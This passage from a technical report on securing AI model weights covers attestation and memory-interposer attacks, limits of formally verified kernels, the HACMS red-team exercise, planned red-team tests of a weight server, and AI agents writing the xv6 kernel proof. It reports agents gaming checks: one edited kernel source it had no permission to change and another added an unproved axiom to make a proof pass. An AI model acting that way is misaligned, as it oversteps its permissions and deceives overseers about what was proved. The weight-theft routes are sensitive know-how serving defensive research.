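The vendors leave physical security to whoever runs the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, since someone has to install a device on the machine. Guarding the building is a reasonable defence against most criminals, but a state could recruit a technician or tamper with memory modules before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their board takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

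Such an attacker would probably go after keys first. The memory encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for 16 weights at 8 bits each. A block of weights therefore has too many possible values for a dictionary of ciphertexts to cover, though a dictionary can cover a small table used in signing. Reading weights directly from the GPU is also difficult, because its memory sits inside the chip package. Gu and colleagues point out that probing inside the package could easily destroy the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

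A thief may not need to enter the developer's building. He can buy a server with a genuine Intel processor, extract its attestation key at home, and sign a report claiming that the server runs the developer's approved software. If the developer's key service accepts any genuine processor, it will encrypt the data key for him. He still needs the encrypted weights and a network route to the service. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer while running the work itself without protection.

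The service should accept only processors on a list that the developer compiled when installing them. This stops an attacker from using a key extracted from someone else's server, but not one extracted from a listed machine. The service also needs to know that the machine in the attestation report is the one at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine.

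### When the model is wrong

A proof can also fail to apply to an ordinary, untampered machine. The proof's model of the hardware has to allow everything the real hardware can do. Allowing extra behavior makes the proof harder to write but leaves it valid, whereas if the model omits some real behavior, the hardware may do something the proof doesn't cover.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested the hardware model behind their proof of the xv6 kernel. The model combines the official RISC-V description of a processor core, written in the Sail language, with their own descriptions of shared memory and devices. They wrote 77 short test programs and ran them on the QEMU emulator and, where possible, on a commercial RISC-V chip and a simulated open-source processor. They then tried to prove that the model could produce each result, and found 35 discrepancies.

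Some errors were harmless, such as a register that listed a feature the model lacked. Others restricted the model too much. For instance, it completed disk requests in the order the kernel sent them, but QEMU's disk could reorder them. The model also initially assumed that every core sees memory writes immediately, which was not true on the emulator. The researchers corrected both errors and changed the affected proofs.

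The official model still differs from some hardware in at least one way. It gives the TLB a fixed size and layout, and discards entries that other hardware may keep. In principle, a kernel that fails to remove an old translation could be correct in the model but unsafe on a real chip.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model that the tests had missed, when they could not complete a proof about page tables. When a program uses a page, the processor may mark the page's table entry as accessed. The model wrote the whole entry back without checking whether another core had just deleted it, so a deleted entry could reappear. The model's maintainers agreed that this was an error. It was fairly safe for software proofs, because the model allowed more behaviours than it should have, but a chip designer who copied it could introduce a real security flaw.

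The xv6 theorem depends on about 24,000 lines of hardware description, more than three times the size of the kernel. Tests can increase confidence in those lines but cannot cover every case. A chip's behavior can also change after testing. AMD disclosed a flaw in how some of its processors checked microcode signatures. The flaw let an administrator load malicious microcode, which could change how the chip ran the same machine code.

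### What better hardware would restore

A verified processor would come with a proof that its circuit design matches the model used in software proofs. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes working alone with AI agents for five weeks to design a small RISC-V chip and submit it for manufacture. Of the 902 one-bit storage elements in the first submission, 288 came from designs checked in Lean. In the revised version, the Lean designs cover arithmetic and data-transfer units, while agents wrote the processor core directly. Automated equivalence checks, not Lean proofs, connect the Lean designs to the final circuit. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chip in May 2027.

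A complete proof of this kind would remove many errors in the hardware model, and could cover timing if the specification included it. It would not show that the factory built the proven design, or stop someone from disturbing the chip's voltage. Open designs let outsiders look for mistakes, but have the same limits. Neither complete proofs nor open designs are available for the GPUs that frontier AI models need.

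A simple core for handling keys is more practical. It could run one program, keep its data on the chip and share no cache with other software. This would remove the cache channel and leave an interposer with no memory traffic to record. An accurate model of a simple core would also be easier to write. The core's firmware and access controls would still need proofs, because the attack on AMD's Milan security processor shows that separation alone is not enough. This approach protects the weights only until a server decrypts them for use.

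Physical security can restore the assumption that nobody has tampered with the machine. A developer can control who opens a server, inspect memory modules on delivery and check later for added devices. These measures do not stop software attacks such as SKYFALL and Mior, but a separate output gate would limit what a remote attacker could take. A developer who rents servers usually has no such gate and depends much more on the processor maker's enclave.

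## How have verified systems fared against attackers and bug hunters?

Professional attackers have tried to take over aircraft running the seL4 microkernel, but they could not reach the flight controls even when they started from a virtual machine they controlled. Bug hunters have had more success with verified software in general. Most of the flaws they have published are in specifications, assumptions and unverified code, but an attacker can exploit those just as well.

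### DARPA's quadcopter and helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the best-documented exercise between 2012 and 2017 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter, several ground vehicles and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles before the rebuild and again after each of three 18-month phases. *The HACMS program* (2017), by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme for DARPA, reports that the red team had six weeks for its first assessment, with all the documentation and source code. *DARPA's HACMS Program*, by Fisher, adds that the attackers sat in on design meetings.

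The original vehicles were easy to attack. The red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, say that breaking into the helicopter took less than an hour because of configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attackers could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

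The first rebuilt quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in a language that rules out memory errors, but it did not use seL4. The researchers proved that the quadcopter would ignore any malformed or unauthenticated message. The red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt it by radio and failed.

seL4 arrived on the quadcopter in the second phase. It ran on the mission computer, which talks to the ground station and passes commands to a separate flight computer. Boeing's engineers moved the helicopter's mission computer to seL4 in stages:

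1. They ran the existing Linux system in a single virtual machine. Klein and colleagues note that this adds no security by itself.
2. They split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them.
3. They replaced the critical parts, including the cryptography and the link to the ground, with small programs running directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in Linux.

For the next test, DARPA gave the red team administrator access to the camera's virtual machine, as if an attack had already succeeded. After another six weeks, the attackers had not broken in remotely or escaped from the virtual machine. They could wreck the camera software, but the vehicles kept flying normally. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks disabled some subsystems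 but did not affect the flight.

### What the red team still found

*The Fracture Project* (2017), the report by Draper Laboratory's red team, describes no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components tested in the final phase. But the vehicles still had vulnerabilities. One aircraft could leave the area its software was meant to keep it in, and a ground vehicle could hit obstacles because its software relied on an incorrect estimate of how quickly it could slow down. In both cases, the specification did not match what the designers wanted.

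Communications fared worse, with the red team finding a counterpart in the final vehicles for nearly every critical weakness in the original vehicles' communications security. DARPA had decided early on that much of this was out of scope. The rules also excluded physical access and hardware attacks, and the aircraft's designers assumed that nobody would jam the radio or steal an operator's credentials. An AI developer could not make the same exclusions, because key release depends on secure communications and stolen credentials are one of the likelier ways to obtain weights.

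DARPA's *HACMS* and DARPA (2025) both say the system has never been hacked. This may be true of the helicopter's flight controls, but readers could easily take it to mean that the red team found nothing. DARPA also says the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in the camera's virtual machine, but the proofs did not guarantee this. For seL4 with virtual machines, Klein and colleagues list only a functional correctness proof, on 32-bit Arm, and the helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor. Careful design and seL4's small size therefore deserve some of the credit for containing the attackers.

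The exercise also tested a different kind of isolation from the one needed to protect weights. On the aircraft, the attackers' virtual machine contained nothing valuable, and seL4 had to keep them away from the keys and controls outside it, whereas on an inference server the weights would already be inside the attackers' virtual machine. The quadcopter's camera software had its own Wi-Fi link, so it could have transmitted any secret it held. HACMS is therefore good evidence that seL4 can protect a key service or an output gate from a compromised component on the same machine, but poor evidence about covert leaks, which nobody reports testing.

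### Later challenges

In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference and invited attendees to attack it. They failed, according to both DARPA and Gernot (2021), a mailing-list post by seL4's Gernot Heiser. Neither source gives the number of attackers, the time they had or the access they started with, so the event adds little to the evidence from the six-week tests.

DARPA has since funded two follow-on programmes. The first, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, produced tools that help ordinary systems engineers build avionics on seL4 (Cofer, 2022). The second, PROVERS, aims to let software developers use formal verification without specialist training. Its 42-month plan includes a red team, but no results from that team appear to be public. As part of PROVERS, Collins Aerospace (2025) has run existing drone software unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, which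 roughly matches the first stage of the helicopter's rebuild.

### Deployments and the lack of known breaches

Public information about where seL4 runs is patchy, and makers and buyers of defence equipment and secure communication devices have good reasons to publish little. The seL4 Foundation's 2026 conference programme lists a talk by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on ten years of work with seL4, including products in real use. Other talks cover satellite software, a small throwable robot used by soldiers and police, and the US Army's robotic ground vehicles. Several of these are still development projects. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine probably faces more attackers than any of these systems, but it has done so only since June 2026.

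No breach of a proved seL4 property is publicly known. How much this should reassure a developer depends on how likely a breach would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a deployed system is secure or has an exploitable flaw. If a flawed system would still have a 90% chance of producing no public report, because few people attack it and successful spies keep quiet, then the lack of reports raises the probability that it is secure only from 50% to 53%:

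0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The 90% figure is an illustration, but it seems reasonable for a military system with few users. A red-team exercise is more informative because someone definitely attacks the system and reports the outcome. But Klein, Andronick and colleagues concede in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the HACMS result "does not prove security".

### A catalogue of bugs

The table sorts published bugs in and around verified systems by cause.

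| System | Bug | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS aircraft | Could leave its permitted area | Wrong specification |
| libcrux, a cryptographic library | Wrong rounding constant for ML-KEM | Wrong specification |
| AI-written cryptographic program | Transposed key derivation | Wrong specification |
| SP1 Hypercube | Mishandled a jump instruction | False assumption |
| Lean's runtime | Buffer overflow | False assumption |
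| seL4 on 32-bit Arm | Cache fault that let programs crash the kernel | False assumption |
| CompCert, a C compiler | Errors in its hardware model | False assumption |
| CompCert | Errors in its front end | Unverified surrounding code |
| lean-zip, a compression library | Crash in its archive reader | Unverified surrounding code |
| seL4 on x86 | A malicious guest and its monitor could take over the kernel | Unverified surrounding code |
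| Three distributed systems | 16 bugs | 3 in specifications, 2 in verification tools, 11 in surrounding code |

The categories overlap. Lean's runtime is unverified code, for instance, but every proof about a running Lean program assumes that it is correct.

The last row comes from a 2017 study in which Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems for coordinating several computers. They found no errors in the verified protocols. Most of the bugs were in the code connecting the verified programs to the network and the disk, and some could crash a server or make it return wrong results. An output gate would need the same kind of connecting code.

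CompCert, a C compiler, offers the clearest comparison with unverified software. Fisher and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which researchers fed randomly generated programs to a range of C compilers and found 325 bugs. Every other compiler had errors in its middle stages, which optimise the program. CompCert's middle stages are verified, and the researchers found no errors there in about six years of processor time.

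*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent test. Its author, kirancodes, asked a Claude agent to find vulnerabilities in lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote with proofs in Lean. He first removed the proofs and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs and watches for crashes. It made almost 106 million runs in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code.

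It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then write far past the end of the reserved space. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow. The toy output gate contains the same mistake. A developer who wrote a real gate in Lean would have to trust this runtime or prove the compiled program correct.

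SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a computer ran a RISC-V program correctly, and its developers had announced Lean proofs for 62 instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the theorem for one of them, JALR, contained a bug. The instruction should add two numbers, set the last bit of the sum to zero and jump to the resulting address, but SP1 did not set the last bit to zero. If the sum was 1,001, the program should have jumped to address 1,000, but SP1 rejected the jump because 1,001 is not a multiple of four.

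The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was a multiple of four, so it did not apply to the faulty case. According to a comment in the source code, a newer version of SP1 would make it possible to prove this assumption. Lean correctly accepted the theorem as written, and the standard RISC-V tests then exposed the bug. Compilers rarely produce such jumps, so the practical harm was probably small. But a similar assumption in a proof about an output gate, for example that `sent` never exceeds `limit`, could hide a serious flaw.

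*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved and the parts they still trust. The table supports this, since part of every system in it was verified, yet users could still run into the bugs.

The catalogue cannot be used to estimate how often verified software fails, because people publish the bugs they find and seldom report searches that found nothing. It also over-represents crashes and wrong answers, which are easy to notice. A fuzzer would not normally detect a gate that leaked weights through its timing or padding.

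### Has frontier AI attacked a verified kernel?

There seems to be no published account of a frontier model attacking seL4, SeKVM or the Nitro Isolation Engine. Anthropic has evaluated how well its Mythos Preview model finds zero-days, but in ordinary software. The lean-zip experiment is the nearest published test, but a compression library is a much simpler target than a kernel because it doesn't have to manage devices, page tables or multiple processor cores.

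This gap would be easy to fill for seL4, since its source code and proofs are public. In a verified configuration, an AI should have the best chance of finding flaws in the parts that the proofs assume to be correct, such as the boot code and cache handling. A way to violate the specification through the verified C code would be far more alarming than another bug in the x86 virtualisation code, because it would mean that something was wrong with the proof, the proof checker or the model of the C language.

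The Nitro engine's source code is still closed, so a comparable test would need Amazon's cooperation, though customers could attack the engine from inside a rented virtual machine.

### Testing a weight-serving system

A red team should attack the same hardware and software that will serve the real model, but with random numbers in place of the weights, so that nothing valuable can be lost and nobody can guess the numbers from knowledge of other models. The team would write its own inference software to try to send the numbers to an accomplice outside. The accomplice submits only the bits he is sure of, and a single error disqualifies the list.

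The cap on the output gate then gives a clear standard for failure. At 36,000 bits a second, the limit in the earlier example, the gate can release about 22 billion bits in a week. If the accomplice submits a correct list noticeably longer than that, the weights are leaking by another route. The team should also try to steal the decryption key, and recovering it even once would count as a failure.

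HACMS gave its attackers source code and administrator access inside one virtual machine. A weight server needs trials from several starting points:

- full control of the inference software and its Linux kernel
- control of the host, its management controller and the storage
- a stolen administrator account for the key-release service
- physical access to a server, with time to install a memory interposer

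The last two would test attacks that the HACMS rules left out. The developer should run these trials separately at first, so that a break-in through the memory bus does not end the exercise before anyone has tested the gate. Later trials can combine them.

A failed attack is weak evidence of security unless the attackers were capable of succeeding. HACMS had its red team attack the original vehicles first to check this. A developer could do the same with an ordinary inference server, and could also plant flaws in some copies of the protected system without telling the attackers which. AlphaProof Code used a similar method, putting old bugs back into test copies of Signal's software. If the red team finds nine out of ten planted flaws, and a real flaw would be about as hard to find, finding no real flaws raises the probability that the system is secure from an assumed 50% to about 91%, compared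 with 53% in the earlier example. Real flaws may be subtler than planted ones, so 91% is probably too high.

Six weeks is also short compared with the years a state could spend. Frontier models can make up some of the difference if the developer gives them the source code, the proofs and a large computing budget. The published results should include that budget, every exclusion and the attacks that failed, so another team can build on them after the next software update.

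## Can language models write proofs about kernels?

Language models have written a machine-checked proof about a complete multicore operating system kernel. The proof does not show that the kernel keeps data secret, and people had to design its main ideas. Progress has still been quick, since in 2024 a leading model could prove only about a quarter of a sample of theorems from seL4, even with every theorem already stated by people.

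### The search loop

A proof assistant checks a proof step by step, so a model can make many mistakes on the way to a correct one. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, describe a system that searches for Isabelle proofs in a loop:

1. Isabelle displays the proof state, which lists the goals still to be proved.
2. A small language model proposes 128 possible next steps.
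3. Isabelle tries each one. It either accepts the step and displays the new goals, or rejects it with an error message.
4. A repair program uses the error messages to correct rejected steps. If a step cites a lemma that does not exist, the program substitutes lemmas with similar names.
5. The search discards new states that repeat an earlier one or have a counterexample. It ranks the rest and continues from the best.

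The loop ends when no goals remain or the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes the 16 most promising states to automated solvers for a last attempt.

The search ranks each path by the average log-probability the model gave its steps so far. Suppose one path has two steps with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and another has a single step with probability 0.25. The longer path is less likely overall, at 0.1, but its average is higher (−1.15 against −1.39), so the search continues with it. Without averaging, the search would favour short paths and rarely finish a long proof.

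Discarding duplicate and unprovable states saves a lot of work. For a theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicate states, and 52% of the rest led to goals with counterexamples, which left roughly 2,250 to explore.

General-purpose coding agents use a looser version of the same loop. An agent edits a proof file, runs the checker, reads the errors and edits the file again.

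### One lemma from seL4

He and colleagues give the example of `cap_swap`, the seL4 operation that exchanges the capabilities in two slots. Simplified, the lemma about it is this Hoare triple:

```
before:     no dangling pointers; c and c' are valid
operation:  put c' in slot a, then c in slot b
after:      no dangling pointers
```

A dangling pointer is an address that a kernel object still holds after the thing at that address has gone. A search for the proof might go like this:

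- The model proposes a step that cites a lemma called `hoare_seq_ext`. Isabelle rejects it with the error "Undefined fact", because the library contains no such lemma.
- The model proposes replacing `cap_swap` with its definition. Isabelle accepts this, and the goal now shows the two writes.
- The model proposes the tactic `wp` with the lemma `set_cap_valid_objs`, under which writing a valid capability to a slot creates no dangling pointers. The tactic starts from the condition wanted at the end and works backwards through both writes. Both capabilities are valid, so no goals remain.

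The human proof is about as short, yet Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading models of late 2025, failed to prove the lemma even after several rounds of error messages. They misused `wp` and cited lemmas that did not exist, including `hoare_seq_ext`.

### Why kernel proofs differ from mathematics

Models were already much better at competition mathematics. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that solved 99.6% of miniF2F, a standard set of mathematical problems. These problems need little background beyond ordinary mathematics, whereas a kernel lemma may depend on definitions and earlier lemmas spread across dozens of layers of files. Giving the model all those files fills its input with mostly irrelevant text.

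The seL4 team also wrote its own tactics, such as `wp`, which rarely appear in the training data of models trained mainly on mathematics. These tactics are hard to learn from proof scripts, which list the commands but not the goals they acted on. He et al. therefore replayed about 26,000 seL4 proofs in Isabelle and recorded the goals before every step, producing 181,887 training examples. After training on these examples, their two small models proved almost 60% of the theorems, even without Sledgehammer, compared with almost none using the same search without this training.

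A kernel also keeps changing. A new feature may need a stronger invariant (a condition that every kernel operation must preserve). Engineers must then prove that every operation preserves the stronger invariant.

*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) aims to make better use of a project's existing proofs. Its system looks for earlier proofs in which the goals changed in a similar way from step to step, even if the wording was different. It then adapts the matching fragment to the new goal. The system works with ordinary language models without extra training.

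### The record on seL4's own theorems

| System | Theorems tested | Help beyond the statement | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene (2024) | 340, sampled | Example proofs and the files on which the theorem depends | 27.06% |
| AutoReal, by Zhang and colleagues | 660, all those in ten chosen files | The definitions and lemmas used in the human proof | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues | About 2,800, mostly a random sample | Isabelle's response to every step, and Sledgehammer | 77.6% |
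| PROMISE, by Ahn and colleagues | A benchmark drawn from seL4 | Fragments of similar proofs | Up to 26 percentage points above earlier methods |

These percentages are not directly comparable. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method on their own benchmark, it proved 5.6% of the theorems, about a fifth of its original score, even with a newer model. PROMISE's largest gain, 26 points or 186%, implies a rise from about 14% to about 40%, so its baseline is also different.

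The systems also differed in what they hid from the model. Selene asked GPT-4 to write each proof, but seL4's proofs have been public for years and may have been in GPT-4's training data. AutoReal kept the test theorems' proofs out of its own training data, but gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. In a test on 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with these hints and 24 without them. AutoReal also writes each proof in one go, without feedback from Isabelle, and had up to 256 attempts per theorem. With five attempts, it proved 37%.

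He and colleagues gave their model no such list, and it often could not find the right lemma. In the failed searches they analysed, about 61% of the errors came from names that did not exist. However, they chose most test theorems at random, so the training data contained many proofs closely related to them. When they instead held back three whole sections of the seL4 project, the success rate fell to 69.8%. Their counts are also slightly inconsistent, since 2,167 successes and 692 failures would make 75.8% overall, not 77.6%.

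All the reported successes lean towards short proofs. AutoReal's 341 proofs contain 670 steps, about two each. He and colleagues' system proved theorems that account for only 36% of the lines in the human proofs. It proved about a fifth of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

AutoReal proved 101 of the 233 theorems in the file for seL4's confidentiality proof, again with the human list of lemmas. In every benchmark, people had already decided what to prove and divided the work into manageable lemmas, which someone verifying a new kernel also has to do.

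### A whole kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich took on this larger task with xv6, a small Unix-like system used for teaching. It has a file system, pipes, processes that can move between cores, and interrupts that can arrive while the kernel is running. The kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. Unlike most verified kernels, xv6 was not written with proofs in mind.

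The two researchers and their Claude agents went from an idea to a finished Rocq proof of about 1.6 million lines in 102 days. Ordinary software tools generated about 331,000 of those lines, and agents wrote the rest. The proof has to cover every machine instruction, and the kernel-specific part has about 109 lines for each line of C and assembly.

The main theorem describes what can appear on the computer's text console. It covers every possible execution of the machine model, with any interleaving of eight cores, the devices and sudden power cuts. The memory holds the compiled kernel at each start, and the disk holds a known set of files at the first one. The theorem then has two parts:

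1. The kernel's invariants always hold.
2. If the user has typed only permitted commands, the console shows only permitted output.

If the user types `echo hello world`, the console may show "hello world" or one of several listed errors, such as an out-of-memory error. If the user saves the word "again" in a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for the letter "a", the only successful output is "again".

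Even these trivial-looking examples would fail if the kernel mishandled memory, interrupts, disk access or crash recovery. The proof also has to cover the shell and the other programs involved. If the user overwrites the shell with junk, the second part of the theorem no longer applies, but the first still does.

The first part also covers hostile programs, because its proof applies to every instruction that a program could run in the processor's unprivileged mode. After each instruction, either the program is still confined to its own memory or the processor has jumped to the kernel's handler. A program therefore can't corrupt the kernel, whatever code it runs.

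### How the proof handles several cores

If the toy output gate ran on two cores, both could read the same value of `sent`, each approve a request that fits under the limit, and then store their new totals. One total would overwrite the other, and the gate would release more than it had counted. The earlier proof did not cover this case because it assumed no other program changed `sent`.

The usual solution is a lock, which only one core can hold at a time. In concurrent separation logic, the logic used for xv6, a proof must show that code owns `sent` whenever it uses it. The lock owns `sent` while it is free. A core takes ownership when it takes the lock and must give it back when it releases the lock. The proof can then go through the gate's instructions in order, as if the machine had one core, and a general theorem extends the result to every interleaving.

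Kaashoek and Zeldovich apply the same idea to registers, page tables and devices. When the kernel asks the disk to fill a buffer by DMA, ownership of that memory passes to the disk until the transfer ends. They know of no earlier machine-checked kernel proof that models a DMA device running alongside the processor. The seL4 proofs assume that devices do not misuse DMA.

### What the people did and what the agents did

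The researchers chose the method, designed the main abstractions and decided which code should own which data. The agents wrote the proofs and drafted many of the intermediate specifications. Nobody had to read the proofs. A wrong intermediate specification would normally prevent the pieces from fitting together, so Rocq would reject the final theorem.

The agents were poor at inventing abstractions. Their first specifications for the file system described the raw contents of disk blocks, and the proofs became too complicated to finish. When the researchers made the agents describe files and directories instead, they completed the work. Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers usually had to discard the work and set a more precise goal. Three parts of the project, including crash recovery, took three attempts each.

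Agents could also help each other. One had spent about two days redesigning a proof about the disk cache, finding new problems each time. The researchers asked two other agents to review its design, and the three exchanged about ten revisions in a few hours. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

Agents sometimes tried to avoid a difficulty instead of solving it. One could not prove that `ialloc`, the function that allocates a disk record for a new file, behaved correctly. In one attempt, it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof easier. In another, it added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers noticed the code change because the agent had no permission to change the official source, and they noticed the axiom because an automatic report listed every axiom.

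The proof had failed because the kernel had a bug. When one process deleted a file, the kernel marked its disk record as free slightly too early. A second process could then reuse the record for a new file and delete that file too, leaving the record marked as in use with no file attached. The space stayed unavailable until the next restart.

### The bugs

The project found ten bugs in the kernel and one in `grep`, a text-search program. It also found two bugs in the hardware description: the page-table error in the official RISC-V model and a fault in the tool that translates that model into Lean.

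One kernel bug resembled the fault in the toy gate. xv6 counts the directory entries that refer to each file but did not check the count for overflow. With enough entries, the count wrapped around to a negative number, and deleting an entry then crashed the kernel.

Another bug weakened the separation between programs. Some RISC-V processors keep old instructions in a cache after the memory they came from has changed. The kernel did not clear this cache before starting a new program, so the processor could have run instructions left over from an earlier one. Developers had tested xv6 only on the QEMU emulator, which does not reproduce this behaviour, so ordinary testing would not have found the bug.

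### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem rules out bad events (safety) but does not guarantee that good ones happen (liveness), so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. Their specifications also make the kernel take locks in a fixed order, which in practice prevents one common kind of deadlock, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

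Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove noninterference either. The xv6 theorem allows a choice between the normal output, several errors and no output, and a secret elsewhere on the machine could affect which of these occurs. A theorem that fixed the exact output for every input would rule this out. For example, all xv6 processes share one pool of memory. A malicious program could use up the pool to signal a 1 and free the memory to signal a 0. A second program could read the signal by checking whether its own requests for memory failed.

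The hardware model also limits where the theorem applies. It assumes that other cores see each core's memory writes in the order it made them, but the RISC-V standard allows processors to reorder some writes. The model includes serial ports, an interrupt controller and a disk, but no network card or GPU. The theorem applies to one exact compiled program, so even a small change to the source breaks many proofs. Agents repaired the proofs for all 26 updates during the project.

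The xv6 proof also assumes that the processor works correctly. Hickey's small RISC-V chip shows that AI agents can help with proofs about circuits too, but no Lean proof connects its processor core to the official RISC-V model.

### What a proof of weight secrecy still needs

The biggest addition would be a proof that compares two runs with different weights. The xv6 theorem describes one run at a time, so it cannot express the candidate specification's condition that weights affect the outside world only through the gate. The step-by-step method that AWS used for its Nitro Isolation Engine is one way to prove such a condition. Doing this for xv6 would require defining when two machine states look the same to an observer, including every register, memory page and device, and probably redesigning shared resources such as the memory pool.

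The proof would also need a verified gate that enforces the limit in bits and a verified loader that keeps the key away from the inference engine. Neither needs a full Unix system, so a developer could start with a much smaller kernel than xv6.

GPUs would be harder because their firmware is closed. But the xv6 proof handles unknown programs by letting them do anything within their own memory, and a developer could treat a GPU the same way if an IOMMU confined it to a fixed area of memory and someone verified the code that sets up the IOMMU. The hardware model would then have to include the IOMMU, as well as the Arm or x86 processors that AI servers use. Timing would need a separate argument, because the xv6 theorem restricts what appears on the console but not when.

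Agents could probably write most of the individual proofs. People would still have to lead in choosing the two-run invariant and deciding which component owns which data, because agents did this kind of design work badly on xv6.

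## What does verification cost now?

Formal verification used to cost hundreds of dollars per line of code. Two researchers using AI agents verified the xv6 kernel for about 45 cents a line in subscriptions. Counting their time and a realistic price for the computing, the cost was perhaps $20 to $40 a line, still ten to twenty times cheaper than the seL4 microkernel. But the theorems agents have proved this cheaply do not yet include the secrecy of model weights.

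### The price of seL4

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a critique of recent AI-written proofs, reports that seL4 took about two person-years to write and about twenty to verify. A table in Heiser's 2019 slides gives 12 person-years for the verification. The higher figure probably includes general proof tools that the team had to build first, since the slides list 8 and 3 person-years for the two main refinement proofs.

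The same table gives 180,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C, or about 20 to one. The ratio is lower for other projects. It is eight to one for the CompCert compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), and *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) gives 13 to one for CertiKOS, a multicore research kernel. seL4's ratio has since risen to about 100 to one as its proofs have grown to cover security and more processors.

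Heiser also compares the life-cycle cost of three operating system kernels:

| Kernel | Assurance | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| L4 Pistachio | Ordinary engineering | $100 |
| seL4 | Machine-checked proof | $400 |
| Green Hills Integrity | Traditional high-assurance certification | $1,000 |

Klein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2017. They estimated that verification cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering but less than full high-assurance certification. A maker of military aircraft that would otherwise pay for certification could therefore save money with a proof, but most other software companies would have paid far more than usual.

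Better programming languages had begun to reduce the cost before AI did. Cogent is a restricted language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the translation is correct, so people only have to reason about the simpler Cogent program. Heiser's slides give a cost of $100 to $260 a line for the manual proofs for parts of a Cogent file system.

### The price of xv6

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus an unstated amount on cloud machines. They took most of their other figures from the agents' logs. About 9% of the logs were missing because the software deletes old transcripts by default.

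| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 102 days |
| Prompts typed by the researchers | 6,058, with a median length of 13 words |
| Agents' running time | 2,153 hours, including waiting for the proof checker |
| Output tokens | 235 million |
| Input tokens | 174 billion |

The largest cost missing from the $3,000 is the researchers' time. Heiser's table implies about $250,000 per person-year. At that rate, two people working full time for 102 days would cost about $140,000, nearly 50 times as much as the subscriptions. They may have worked part time, which would lower this estimate, but a company would struggle to hire people with their experience at an average salary.

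The subscription fees may also understate the cost of the computing, because they stay the same however many tokens an agent processes. The agents read about 740 tokens for every one they wrote, since an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. Almost all of that input was cached, and providers usually sell cached input at a large discount. The recorded tokens would cost about $100,000, mostly for cached input, at illustrative prices of $25 per million output tokens, $5 per million new input tokens and 50 cents per million cached ones.

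Developers can reduce this cost by using expensive models sparingly. For large changes, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had their most capable model plan the work and assigned well-defined proofs to less capable models. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* recommends searching for counterexamples before starting a proof, so that agents don't waste tokens trying to prove a faulty program correct.

The project also started from free software that had taken others years to build, including the official RISC-V description and a library for reasoning about concurrent programs. About a fifth of the 1.27 million lines the agents wrote concern the processor, the devices or the logic rather than xv6 itself. A team verifying another RISC-V kernel could reuse many of those lines.

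### Proofs about 123 libraries

The xv6 project was a single case, led by two experts. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes an attempt to verify many existing programs with AI-written proofs and little human work on each. Anthropic carried out the study with Theorem, a formal-methods company, and published it in October 2026. Zeldovich is a co-author, so this study and the xv6 project are not fully independent evidence.

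The study avoided the slow work of writing specifications by reusing tests. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, a short program that takes random bytes and passes them to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how the study turned each harness into a theorem:

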